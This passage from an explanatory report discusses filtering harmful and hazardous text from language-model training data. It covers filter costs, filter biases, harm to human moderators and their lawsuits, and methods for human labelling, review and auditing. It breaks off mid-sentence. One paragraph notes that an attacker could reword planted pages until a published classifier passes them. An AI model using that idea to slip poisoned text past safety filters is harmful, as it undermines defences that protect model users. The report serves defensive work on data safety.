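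Meta reports the opposite result. In November 2026, it told the *Guardian* that its newest AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they act against posts and find 10% more violations, as Harrison Dupré reports. These figures are presumably relative, so if reviewers were wrong in 10% of the cases where they acted, the AI would be wrong in 8.7%. If reviewers found 60% of violations, the AI would find 66%. Meta did not give the underlying rates or say how it ran the tests, and it was replacing reviewers with these systems at the time.

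Neither comparison used web documents, and both dealt with material that ordinary moderators understand. They suggest that models can find that kind of material as well as people can, but their results differ on whether models or people raise more false alarms. A fair test for hazardous science would have to compare a filter with specialists.

### What a million documents costs

Two rules of thumb make it possible to estimate a classifier's cost before running it. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and about six to train on one. Suppose a classifier with *c* parameters reads a share *s* of the corpus, and the developer then trains a model with *m* parameters on the same corpus. As a share of the training computation, filtering costs about

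*sc* / 3*m*.

Running a 224-million-parameter classifier, the size Rathi and Radford used, over all the training data would add about 1% to the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Filtering the same data by prompting a model as large as the one being trained would add about a third, which helps explain why Anthropic didn't run Sonnet over its whole corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their entire filter took 0.83% as much computation as training. About two thirds of that went to having Llama label and rewrite examples, which a developer has to do only once. The 0.83% counts arithmetic operations, not time on the chips. The filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Filtering therefore took about 18% as much chip time as training, probably because small classifiers use large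 chips inefficiently.

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an H100, the filtering run would cost about $8,600 for 410 million documents, or $21 per million. The table compares this with the cost of other methods. The costs for prompted models assume documents of 1,220 tokens and the per-token prices that Levi and colleagues paid, and they exclude the cost of processing the instructions. The costs for human reviewers use the price that OpenAI paid Sama.

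| Method | Cost per million documents | Cost for a corpus the size of Qwen3's |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, then small classifier | $21 | $0.6 million |
| Prompted small model (GPT-4o mini) | $90 | $2.7 million |
| Prompted larger model (GPT-4o) | $1,500 | $45 million |
| Person, 400 documents a shift | $220,000 | $6.4 billion |
| Person, reading in full | $810,000 | $24 billion |

Having a person skim a document costs about 10,000 times as much as running the cheapest filter here on it, and about 140 times as much as running the most expensive. No plausible change in wages or chip prices would close that gap. Having people skim only the 0.94% of documents on the shorter biology list would cost about $60 million, a hundred times as much as the filter that produced the list.

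The filter's price does not include the human work behind it. O'Brien and colleagues report that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. That comes to about $490 per million documents when spread over their 410 million documents, far more than the cost of computing, but about $7 per million when spread over a corpus the size of Qwen3's.

### The case against filters

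Filters look most accurate on tests that models helped to make. Llama chose the words on O'Brien and colleagues' list and labelled the web documents in one of their test sets. Claude wrote Anthropic's test documents. Maini and colleagues attribute the 10,000 examples used for one of their classifiers to GPT-4 in one place and call them "expert-annotated" in another. If the labelling model consistently mislabels some kind of document, the classifier will learn the same mistakes, and the test will count them as correct.

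Human review has a milder form of this problem, since reviewers who check their own work, like the barristers in the Irish case, may overlook their mistakes. But a developer can have a second, independent group of people check the work. An equally independent second model is harder to find, because developers train their models on much the same web text and sometimes on the output of each other's models.

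O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English corpus using a list of terms taken from scientific papers. A page on the same subject in a smaller language, such as Estonian, might contain few of those terms, and their experiment could not have shown whether such pages got through. The models that Levi and colleagues tested also did worse in languages other than English.

Human review has a similar weakness, because moderators are scarce in many of these languages. A fluent Estonian reviewer may well judge an Estonian page better than a model does, but a model costs about the same to run in any language.

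**Text by and about minorities.** A support forum for gay teenagers may contain many of the same words as pornography and abuse, because its users discuss sex and quote the insults they receive. A word list can't separate such a forum from that material, and a classifier trained on careless labels may not either. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested several of the filtering methods they had surveyed and found that they reduced harmful text but also reduced the representation of groups that face discrimination.

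Rewriting text instead of removing it doesn't fully solve this. In one example, Maini and colleagues' model turned an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent gently explains lynching to a child. The excerpt they print condemns racism but leaves out Duluth, the date and the number of victims.

Human reviewers are clearly biased too, because their own beliefs affect what they consider toxic. Classifiers often learn from human labels, so some of the filters' bias probably came from the labellers.

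A filter that can't recognise a certain kind of page will miss it throughout the corpus, whereas a tired reviewer who misses a page affects only that page. Suppose 1,000 hazardous documents cover 50 procedures, with 20 documents on each, and both the reviewers and the filter catch 98% of them. The reviewers' 20 misses might be scattered over 15 or 20 procedures, but the filter's 20 misses could all describe the same one. A model would probably learn that procedure much better than any of the scattered ones.

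An attacker can also exploit a filter's consistency. Maini and colleagues published one of their classifiers for other developers to use, so anyone planting text could reword a page until the classifier passed it. Adding another AI system as a check may not help if it makes the same mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.

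Reviewers share some mistakes too, but their lapses of attention are mostly independent. A filter's consistent mistakes, however, are much easier to repair. Once someone notices that a filter misses a certain kind of page, the developer can retrain it and rerun it over a corpus the size of Qwen3's for about $0.6 million. Human reviewers would have to reread the whole corpus, and they would make new mistakes.

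## What the work does to reviewers

People paid to read descriptions of rape or torture can suffer lasting harm. An automated filter avoids this, so a developer has to consider the harm when deciding whether to use human reviewers. Most of the evidence of this harm comes from social media moderators, who usually see images and video as well as text.

### Different kinds of harm

Reviewers can develop several conditions from this work. These have different causes, but people often call them all "trauma."

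Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence. American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual also counts repeated on-screen exposure to details of such events, if it is part of someone's job. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) lists the main symptoms as unwanted thoughts, avoidance of reminders, negative emotions such as guilt, and constant alertness.

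Secondary traumatic stress has similar symptoms, but it comes from contact with other people's suffering. Vicarious trauma is a slower change in how someone sees the world. Gonzalez and Matias mention moderators of child abuse material who came to distrust other people and avoid children.

Distress is a much broader term for what general questionnaires about anxiety, low mood and poor sleep measure. A high score isn't a diagnosis. Burnout means exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of achieving little. Any relentless job can cause it, so people could burn out from reading harmless web pages all day.

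Reviewers can also suffer from how their employer treats them. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports that one Kenyan worker accuses Meta and its contractor Sama of intimidation and of dismissing people who didn't obey. Low pay, close monitoring and secrecy are harmful in themselves, and secrecy may also make mental illness worse. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators and found that those who had told fewer people about their work tended to have worse PTSD and depression symptoms. Illness could also make people talk less, so the survey can't show which came first.

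### What the surveys found

For years nobody knew how common these conditions were among moderators. The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* noted that no baseline rates existed.

One of the first large surveys, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and 167 people completed it. It measured distress with the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week with a maximum score of 40. On this measure, 34.6% of respondents had moderate to severe distress. But the survey had no comparison group, and moderators hurt by the job may have been more eager to take part.

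Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, dealt with the recruitment problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators responded. Of those, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 17.2% of students in another study. Their average distress score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier study of the general population. These comparisons are rough, because the moderators were mostly young men in Asia. Unexpectedly, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved.

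Of these studies, only the one by Gauthier and colleagues had both a comparison group and clinical interviews. Its first sample was 166 moderators who worked for contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines and only filled in questionnaires. Its second sample was 19 moderators and a combined 26 data labellers and technical support workers recruited around Seattle, and trained interviewers assessed all of them.

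| | Moderators abroad | US moderators | US comparison workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, by interview | no interviews | 5.3% (1 person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | no interviews | 15.8% (3 people) | 0% |

Five of the 19 US moderators screened positive for PTSD on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Headlines based on questionnaires could therefore overstate the rate of PTSD several times over. The diagnosed rate of 5.3% is also within the range of one-year rates found in surveys of general populations, 0.2% to 8.4%.

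The PTSD comparison is weaker than it looks because interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced an event that counts as traumatic. All 19 moderators qualified because of their work, but only one of the 26 comparison workers did, and the study seems to have scored the other 25 as zero. The result for mood disorders doesn't have this problem, but it is based on three people, and the difference had disappeared three months later. The comparison workers were more likely to drink at hazardous levels.

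None of these surveys can show that moderation caused the illness. In the US sample, 58% of moderators had experienced major depression at some point, compared with 27% of the comparison workers, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. The surveys also missed people who had already quit, possibly because they were ill. Gonzalez and Matias found that researchers have rarely validated the standard questionnaires in the countries where most moderators live, so a cut-off score may not mean the same thing in Manila as in Seattle.

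### Is text easier to bear?

Reviewers of a text corpus would not have to watch graphic videos, but people who labelled text for OpenAI's toxicity filter have described serious harm. One worker at the contractor Sama told *Time* in 2023 that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the same project, told the *Guardian* that year that he had read up to 700 passages a day, many about sexual violence. He said he became suspicious of the people around him, and that his wife left him while she was pregnant.

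Research on other jobs supports the idea that words alone can do harm. Gonzalez and Matias cite a review of 15 projects in which 45% of people working with refugees had secondary traumatic stress, including intrusive memories of stories they had only heard. They also cite research linking work with hate speech to intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. More than three quarters of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey had seen hate speech, compared with about a third who had seen child abuse material.

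Video is probably worse per item, because it is harder to stay detached when you can see every second of an event. Science Focus' *Content moderators pay a psychological toll to keep social media clean* describes research by Arija Birze, who interviewed police, lawyers and court staff and found that violent video brought them emotionally closer to events.

Readers, however, have to picture the scene themselves. In Gauthier and colleagues' larger sample, moderators who habitually think in images had somewhat worse PTSD symptoms, though the smaller sample showed no clear link. Nobody seems to have compared moderators who only read with moderators who only watch. The rates in the table are probably too high for people reading text, but it would be unsafe to assume their true rate is close to zero.

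### How much harmful text one person would read

At 400 documents a shift, a reviewer gets through 92,000 a year. How many of those are harmful depends almost entirely on how the developer uses the reviewer.

| Use of review | Share harmful | Harmful documents per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, rare material | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |
| Full review, toxic text | 4% | 3,700 |
| Flag review, if half the flags are correct | 50% | 46,000 |

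The first reviewer reads a harmful document about once every five weeks, while the last reads 200 every shift. An audit of 10,000 documents would find about one harmful document if such documents are as rare as the first reviewer finds them, or 400 if the auditors count toxic text.

Flag review needs fewer reviewers than full review, but each of them reads far more harmful documents. If one document in 10,000 were harmful, a corpus the size of Qwen3's would contain about 2.95 million harmful documents. Under full review, 320,000 people would read about nine each. If a filter caught 90% of the harmful documents and half of its flags were correct, 58 people could check all the flags in a year, but they would read about 46,000 harmful documents each. The total number of times someone reads a harmful document would fall only from 2.95 million to 2.65 million.

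Whether it is better to spread that exposure thinly depends on how harm increases with exposure. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. If that pattern is causal, seeing one harmful document every five weeks would do most people little harm, while seeing 200 a day could do a lot.

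Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between moderators' symptoms and the hours they spent each day on distressing content. But most of the moderators spent four hours a day or less on it, perhaps because employers had set limits, so the study couldn't show what happens to people who spend all day on it.

The harm to reviewers also depends on what they read. A reviewer who reads 46,000 virology papers may be bored and exhausted, but is unlikely to have nightmares about them. The figures on PTSD apply to abusive text and to illegal material such as descriptions of child abuse.

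### How many people might become ill

Checking flags from the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues would take roughly 3,000 people for the short list and 27,000 for the long one. The next table estimates how workforces of those sizes might be affected if they checked disturbing text instead. The low estimates use the interviews with US moderators, and the high ones use the questionnaires from the international sample. For comparison, reviewing all the toxic pages in a Qwen3-sized corpus would take about 12,500 people.

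| Condition | Rate | Among 3,000 | Among 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 5–26% | 160–780 | 1,400–7,000 |
| Depression or another mood disorder | 16–49% | 470–1,500 | 4,300–13,000 |

The two rows overlap, since many people have both conditions, so they shouldn't be added together.

Some of these people would have been ill in any job. On the questionnaires, the PTSD rate was 11 percentage points higher among US moderators than among comparison workers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, it would mean about 330 extra cases among 3,000 people, or 2,900 among 27,000.

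Even these ranges look more precise than they are. One case among 19 people is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 26%. The estimate would be lower if text is less harmful than what those moderators saw, as it may be, but higher if a full shift of flagged material is more intense than what they did, as it probably is. Turnover adds to the number of people at risk. If half the workers left during the year and the developer replaced them, 3,000 jobs would expose 4,500 people.

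### What the courts have done

Moderators in the United States sued Microsoft and Facebook after developing PTSD. Facebook settled in 2020 for $52 million (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026, *No Evidence of Protection*). Newton reported in The Verge that the settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators. That averages about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each moderator was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis were due more. Because Facebook settled, no court ruled on whether the work had caused the moderators' illness.

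In Kenya, 185 former Facebook moderators sued Meta and its contractors. In December 2024, their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had assessed 144 of the moderators and found severe PTSD in 81%, according to press reports. That is far higher than in any of the surveys. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological injury are more likely than their colleagues to be injured, so the figure doesn't show the rate among moderators in general.

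*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports on a claim by 30 former moderators, who want 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $28 million, from Meta and Sama. In November, the dispute was still over whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed, although Kenya's Court of Appeal had ruled a few months earlier that Meta could face trial there.

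The claimants may find it hard to collect anything from Sama. It announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi in April, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, it told creditors that it was winding down and blamed lawsuits, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. A developer that hires reviewers through a contractor should expect injured workers to seek compensation from the developer.

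The *Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that lawyers in Ghana were preparing claims in April 2025 on behalf of moderators in Accra who said the work had left them with depression and anxiety. It isn't clear how far those claims have progressed since.

Spain has gone furthest in attributing moderators' mental illness to their work. Spence and DeMarco cite a 2024 report that a court ruled a Facebook moderator's mental illness was due to his work. Psychiatrists at a Barcelona hospital have also published a case of PTSD from moderation (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*).

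A newer Spanish case is mainly about jobs. Telus, which moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after Meta ended the contract. In September 2026, a small union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The union calls them retaliation because more than half of the workers had taken legal action over pay differences between languages, and some had sued over the psychological toll. Meta and Telus say the reasons were economic. The court hasn't said when it will rule.

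### What might protect reviewers

Companies already offer moderators several kinds of protection, and few of them have held up well in tests.

Blurring images or turning them grey is one of the best-studied ways to reduce harm to moderators. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, had 309 people act as moderators and judge 32 images, most of them disturbing. They randomly gave each person normal, grey or blurred versions. All three groups became more anxious by about the same amount and had similar numbers of intrusive memories afterwards. Letting 365 other people choose their own format didn't help either. Few of the participants were real moderators, and the task lasted minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of work.

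The people who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details. If that is why blurring failed, hiding a document's worst sentences may not work either, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Mental tricks have done no better. Guides for journalists recommend imagining a pane of bulletproof glass in front of the images. McDonough and colleagues asked 100 people to do this and found no benefit over a control group of 102. They also describe an experiment in which pictures of baby animals during breaks made experienced moderators more stressed.

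The evidence on counselling is mixed. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but weren't significantly less distressed. Most said the service made them feel heard or valued. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. Workers on the OpenAI project told *Time* that productivity targets left them little time for counselling.

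The outsourcing company TaskUs has published a more favourable result for its own resilience training. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 TaskUs moderators and found that secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50. The abstract lists burnout among the outcomes that declined, but the tables show average burnout rising from 17.5 to 18.0. All of the moderators had access to the training, so the study cannot show how they would have done without it.

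Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey. Judging by the published averages, the 180 who didn't had started with slightly more secondary traumatic stress, at about 21.8 compared with 20.2. Some hadn't worked there long enough, but if others left because they were struggling, the training would look more effective than it was. All the researchers worked for TaskUs.

Good colleagues may matter more than any of these programmes. In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, moderators with supportive colleagues were less distressed, as were those who heard how their work helped users. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors and for guilt about taking breaks, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. A developer could apply this cheaply by having reviewers work in teams and telling them what their decisions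 achieved. But distress might also affect support, since distressed people may withdraw from colleagues.

Limits on exposure have a better rationale than most remedies, given the difference between daily and weekly exposure, but they cost more. If reviewers spent only half of each shift on flagged text, the developer would need twice as many reviewers. Each would read 23,000 harmful documents a year instead of 46,000, but the total number read by all reviewers would stay the same. Rotating people between abusive and harmless material also spreads the same exposure over more reviewers. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotation and compulsory breaks, but neither they nor Gauthier and colleagues tested these measures in an experiment.

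None of these studies varied pay. Better pay would remedy the unfairness of low wages and let people pay for treatment or leave the job, but it probably wouldn't prevent illness. More than half of the US moderators in the study by Gauthier and colleagues earned at least $90,000 a year, and three of the 19 had a current mood disorder.

Having a model settle the clear cases is the only remedy here that reduces the total amount of harmful text people read. If the model could confirm nine in ten of the harmful flags, people would read 265,000 harmful documents in the example corpus instead of 2.65 million. But nobody would check the flags it confirmed, and the tenth left for people might be the hardest to judge.

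### Finding abuse images without looking at them

The law bars ordinary reviewers from checking some material, regardless of how much it might harm them. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. He took links that the dataset's own safety scores marked as likely to be unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known abuse images. The fingerprint still matches if someone resizes the image or edits it slightly. He also used software to look for similar images near the matches. This produced 3,226 suspected cases. The researchers didn't view the images, and the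 Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm matches.

LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024, it released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. These made up about one link in 2.6 million, so a person looking at 400 images a shift would come across one roughly every 28 years.

Hiring people to look through the images instead would probably have been a crime, because the reviewers would have had to download them. In the United States, knowingly possessing such an image is illegal, with no general exemption for researchers or people who build datasets. Social media moderators do see this material, but they work within a legal system for reporting it to the authorities, and specialist hotlines have their own arrangements with governments.

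Fingerprints can find only images that someone has already identified. They are less useful for text, because rewording a passage completely changes its fingerprint and there is no comparable collection of known documents. Written descriptions of abuse are legal to possess in many places, but some countries, such as Canada, ban some of them. A developer would need legal advice in every country where its reviewers work before giving them such text.

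### Is it wrong to pay people to do this?

Some critics think that no wage could make this work acceptable. They argue that an employer who hires thousands of people to read accounts of abuse knows that some will become ill, even if nobody can say which ones. The benefit goes mainly to a company and its customers, who are mostly richer than the reviewers. Someone in Nairobi with no other offer of work can't meaningfully refuse, and higher pay makes it even harder to refuse. On this view, the employer is buying people's health, which it has no right to do.

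Defenders reply that societies accept similar risks in other jobs. Paramedics and police officers see terrible things, and people generally demand training, decent pay and medical care for them rather than an end to the job. They also argue that adults who know the risk and can leave should be free to decide whether it is worth taking, and that a ban would take away both that choice and the income.

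This reply is weak because reviewers may not be able to learn the risk they are accepting. Informed consent requires a fair description of that risk, and the best interview study of moderators' PTSD had only 19 participants. A recruiter could still be honest about the material, the uncertainty and the support on offer. But if a confidentiality agreement stops current workers from talking, applicants can't learn even what those workers know.

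The comparison with paramedics also depends on the work being necessary. If a paramedic stays at home, someone may die. Removing the last abusive pages from a corpus may achieve very little, since small models seem to tolerate a few percent of such text if the developer corrects the models afterwards. It is hard to justify making hundreds of people ill for that, even with their consent. A small labelling project is much easier to defend. If ten people each read the same 5,000 documents, half of them harmful, they would read a harmful document 25,000 times in total, about half of what one full-time flag reviewer would face in a year.

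Workers have mostly asked for better jobs. Kenyan moderators for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in 2023 to form a union. One of the moderators Hellerstein interviewed for *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) had to review a video of killings in Ethiopia within weeks of starting, and recognised friends in it. According to Ngugi, the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing.

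Many also object to losing the work. The Barcelona union wants the laid-off moderators rehired, although it also cites the job's psychological toll. TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike in 2025 over plans to replace them with AI and contractors, and demanded severance pay of three years' salary. These positions are consistent, because someone made ill by a job can want it to be safer and still be worse off without it if they depend on it for income and health care.

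Their objection is strongest when the employer already has a workforce, because those reviewers have taken the risk and may need treatment for years. A developer that has never hired reviewers has no duty to offer anyone a dangerous job. If it hires them, it should budget for care that continues after the contract ends, including for reviewers who are replaced by a filter trained on their labels.

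## What people can add to an automated filter

Software can filter a corpus the size of Qwen3's for about $0.6 million. People still have to decide what the software should remove, provide examples to train it, settle some of the difficult cases, and check the text it keeps. An ordinary hiring budget could cover these jobs, but not human review of the full corpus.

### Writing the rules

A filter applies its instructions to billions of documents, so one vague word can cause the same mistake millions of times. For example, specialists might disagree about what counts as a "usable" method under the passage rule, and two filters might apply the word differently.

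One way to find such words is to rephrase the rule and see which decisions change. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, did this with rules for moderating online posts:

1. A person drafts the rule.
2. A language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and a person corrects the result.
3. Labelling software built on GPT-4 applies both versions to the same texts.
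4. People read only the texts that get different labels, and decide which label follows the original rule.
5. They clarify the wording that caused the disagreements and start again, until the two versions produce nearly the same labels, with an F1 above 0.9.

The researchers wrote rules for seven subjects this way, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and trained a small model to apply them. On their own tests, the model reached an F1 of 91% for hate speech but only 73% for harassment. They don't know whether harassment is harder to judge or their data on it were worse.

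The method saves a lot of reading, but people never see a text that both versions mislabel in the same way. Such errors could be common because the same software applies both versions. A developer should therefore also have people check a random sample of the texts whose labels match.

It also works only for rules that can be applied using the text alone. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately avoided criteria that, like the purpose rule, depend on an author's intentions. A developer who wants to keep survivors' accounts of abuse would have to list them as an exception and describe how to recognize them.

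Rules for specialist text may need few expert labels. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) improved instructions for marking the names of diseases and other biomedical terms, using ten documents that experts had already labelled. A model labelled the same ten documents, software found the model's most common kind of error, and the model proposed a new rule to prevent it. In one round, the model had missed conditions in lists of a patient's symptoms, so it added a rule about such lists, with exceptions. The software discarded any new rule that didn't improve the labels.

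Kim and colleagues tested the results on another 100 documents and concluded that the method worked but left "substantial room for improvement". Deciding whether a word names a disease is also much easier than deciding whether a method is dangerous. Ten documents would contain few of the exceptions that a safety rule needs, so a few hundred would be a better start. Two people could probably write and test the rules for one kind of text in about six months, if at least one of them knows the subject.

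### Labelling examples

Suppose a developer can pay people to label 5,000 documents. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 5,000 will probably contain none, and a filter can't learn much from that sample.

Active learning uses the filter to choose which documents people label. The developer trains a rough version on a few hundred labelled documents and runs it on unlabelled text. People then label the documents with the least certain scores, such as those near 0.5, and the developer retrains the filter and repeats the process. A medical filter, for example, might learn more about where to draw the line from a guide to wilderness first aid than from another hotel listing.

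OpenAI used a variant of this in 2022 to keep violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred examples for each category and trained a classifier. OpenAI then used two methods to choose more images for people to label.

To reduce the classifier's false alarms, OpenAI set its threshold low enough to flag nearly every bad image, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, which also spared the labellers some disturbing material. But this method could not find the bad images that the classifier missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, holding back different labelled images each time, and noted which bad images these versions tended to miss. Software then searched the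 unlabelled collection for similar images, and people labelled those too.

The finished filter removed about 5% of the images, and most of those it removed broke no rule. It also removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, compared with 6% for "man". Staff had noticed the imbalance in pictures that an earlier model generated, and confirmed it by counting words. They then largely corrected it by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

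OpenAI also used active learning for text. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues describe a moderation system that combines active learning with detailed labelling instructions and checks on the labels in order to capture rare events.

Active learning works best on documents similar to the filter's training examples. If none of the first few hundred examples covers a certain laboratory technique, the filter may confidently give pages about it a score of 0.01, and nobody will label them. Searching for similar documents has the same limitation, because the search starts from known examples. A developer should therefore let specialists look for some of the documents themselves. The developer also needs a separate test set, because documents chosen for their difficulty don't show how the filter performs on ordinary text.

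People can also label a small sample of the data so that developers can choose a model to label the rest. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model of the same name, describes using this method to find ideologically controversial prompts in the data used after pretraining. The developers collected 800 labels from volunteers at two universities and used them to compare four models, each with four versions of the labeling prompt.

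The accuracy of the 16 combinations of model and prompt ranged from 59% to 73%. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the model. Llama 3.3 70B scored 72% with one prompt and 60% with another. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the volunteers labelled only part of the dataset. Their labels were used to select and calibrate a classifier, which then labelled the rest.

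Even the best combination disagreed with the volunteers' labels about a quarter of the time. But any two volunteers agreed on only 66% of items, so some of those errors were probably disagreements about what counts as controversial, and more careful rules might have helped more than a better model.

Singapore's government technology agency used people's labels in a similar way for LionGuard 2, a filter designed to handle local slang and mixtures of languages. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) had six people and six language models label examples, then tested statistically whether each model could replace a human annotator. The three models whose labels best matched the people's then labelled all the data. The researchers discarded texts on which the three disagreed and trained the filter on 26,207 of the remaining texts.

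A filter trained only on comments from Singaporean forums had an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for one trained only on public English datasets. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to the local comments lowered the score on one Tamil test from 51% to 23%. Local people are therefore useful for finding text as well as labelling it. They can also catch bad translations. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), native speakers checked random samples from a related test set, which had 1,341 examples in each of four languages, to make sure the translations were still harmful.

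Tan and colleagues got better results by discarding disputed texts than by taking a majority vote, but those may be the texts where human help would improve a filter most. A developer with a budget for human labels could afford to send them to people instead. If three people each labelled the same 5,000 documents at 70 a shift, the pace Sama reported, the work would take just under one person-year in total and cost about $19,000 at the price OpenAI paid Sama.

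### Deciding flagged and uncertain cases

In flag review, a document leaves the corpus only if the filter flags it and a reviewer agrees. Each error rate is therefore a product:

final recall = filter's recall × reviewers' recall

final false-positive rate = filter's false-positive rate × reviewers' false-positive rate.

Having people review the documents a filter flags never raises recall and usually lowers it, because reviewers see only what the filter caught and may mistakenly clear some harmful documents. If a filter has 99% recall and reviewers recognise 95% of the harmful documents it flags, the two together remove only 94% of all harmful documents. For hazardous technical text, where recall probably has to exceed 99%, a developer should usually accept the filter's false alarms rather than have people review its flags.

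People can improve recall only by reviewing documents that the filter would otherwise keep. The developer could set two score thresholds, remove everything above the upper one, keep everything below the lower one, and send the rest to people. This helps only if the filter's mistakes mostly fall between the two thresholds.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had several open models judge about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven existing safety datasets. Hu ranked each model's decisions by its confidence and calculated how many errors would remain among the rest if people took over the least confident decisions.

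| Model | Error rate on all items | After removing the least confident fifth | After removing the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

The fifth of items on which Qwen was least confident contained 57% of its errors, so checking those items would be a good use of people's time. For OLMo, that fifth contained only 28% of the errors, not much more than the 20% expected in a random fifth. OLMo missed over half of the harmful items, including a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children.

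All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. A simple correction made their stated confidence more realistic, but it didn't change the items' ranking by confidence, so people would still have reviewed the same ones. The most useful measure of confidence was the probability a model assigned to its answer, which some commercial models don't provide. A developer should test a model for this before setting up a review team to work with it.

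These models are small by current standards, and a real corpus contains far less harmful text than Hu's test. A real corpus is also much too large for the same approach, and people could review only a tiny part of it. In a corpus the size of Qwen3's, the fifth that the filter is least confident about would be 5.9 billion documents, which would take 64,000 person-years to review at 400 documents a shift.

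Before setting a filter's threshold, people have to decide how many harmless documents they would give up to remove one harmful one. In Hu's test, OLMo wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen wrongly flagged 19% and missed 9%. If one document in 10,000 is harmful and those rates hold, OLMo is the better filter unless missing a harmful document is about 1,900 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Missing a document might be that bad if it explains how to make a virus more dangerous, but probably not if it only contains an insult.

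Decisions about single documents also barely change the corpus. A reviewer who restored 92,000 documents in a year would add back 0.0003% of it. Human review is worthwhile mainly when one decision affects many documents. If a filter removes most of a support forum for gay teenagers, one person can read a sample, restore the whole forum and report the mistake to whoever retrains the filter. Software can find such cases by counting the documents removed from each website, much as OpenAI counted words in captions. Reviewing 20,000 websites at half an hour each would take about six person-years.

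### Auditing what remains

Auditors can learn something about documents they haven't read, even if their sample contains nothing harmful. Suppose a share *p* of the corpus is harmful. If they check *n* documents at random, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5% and take logarithms:

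*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

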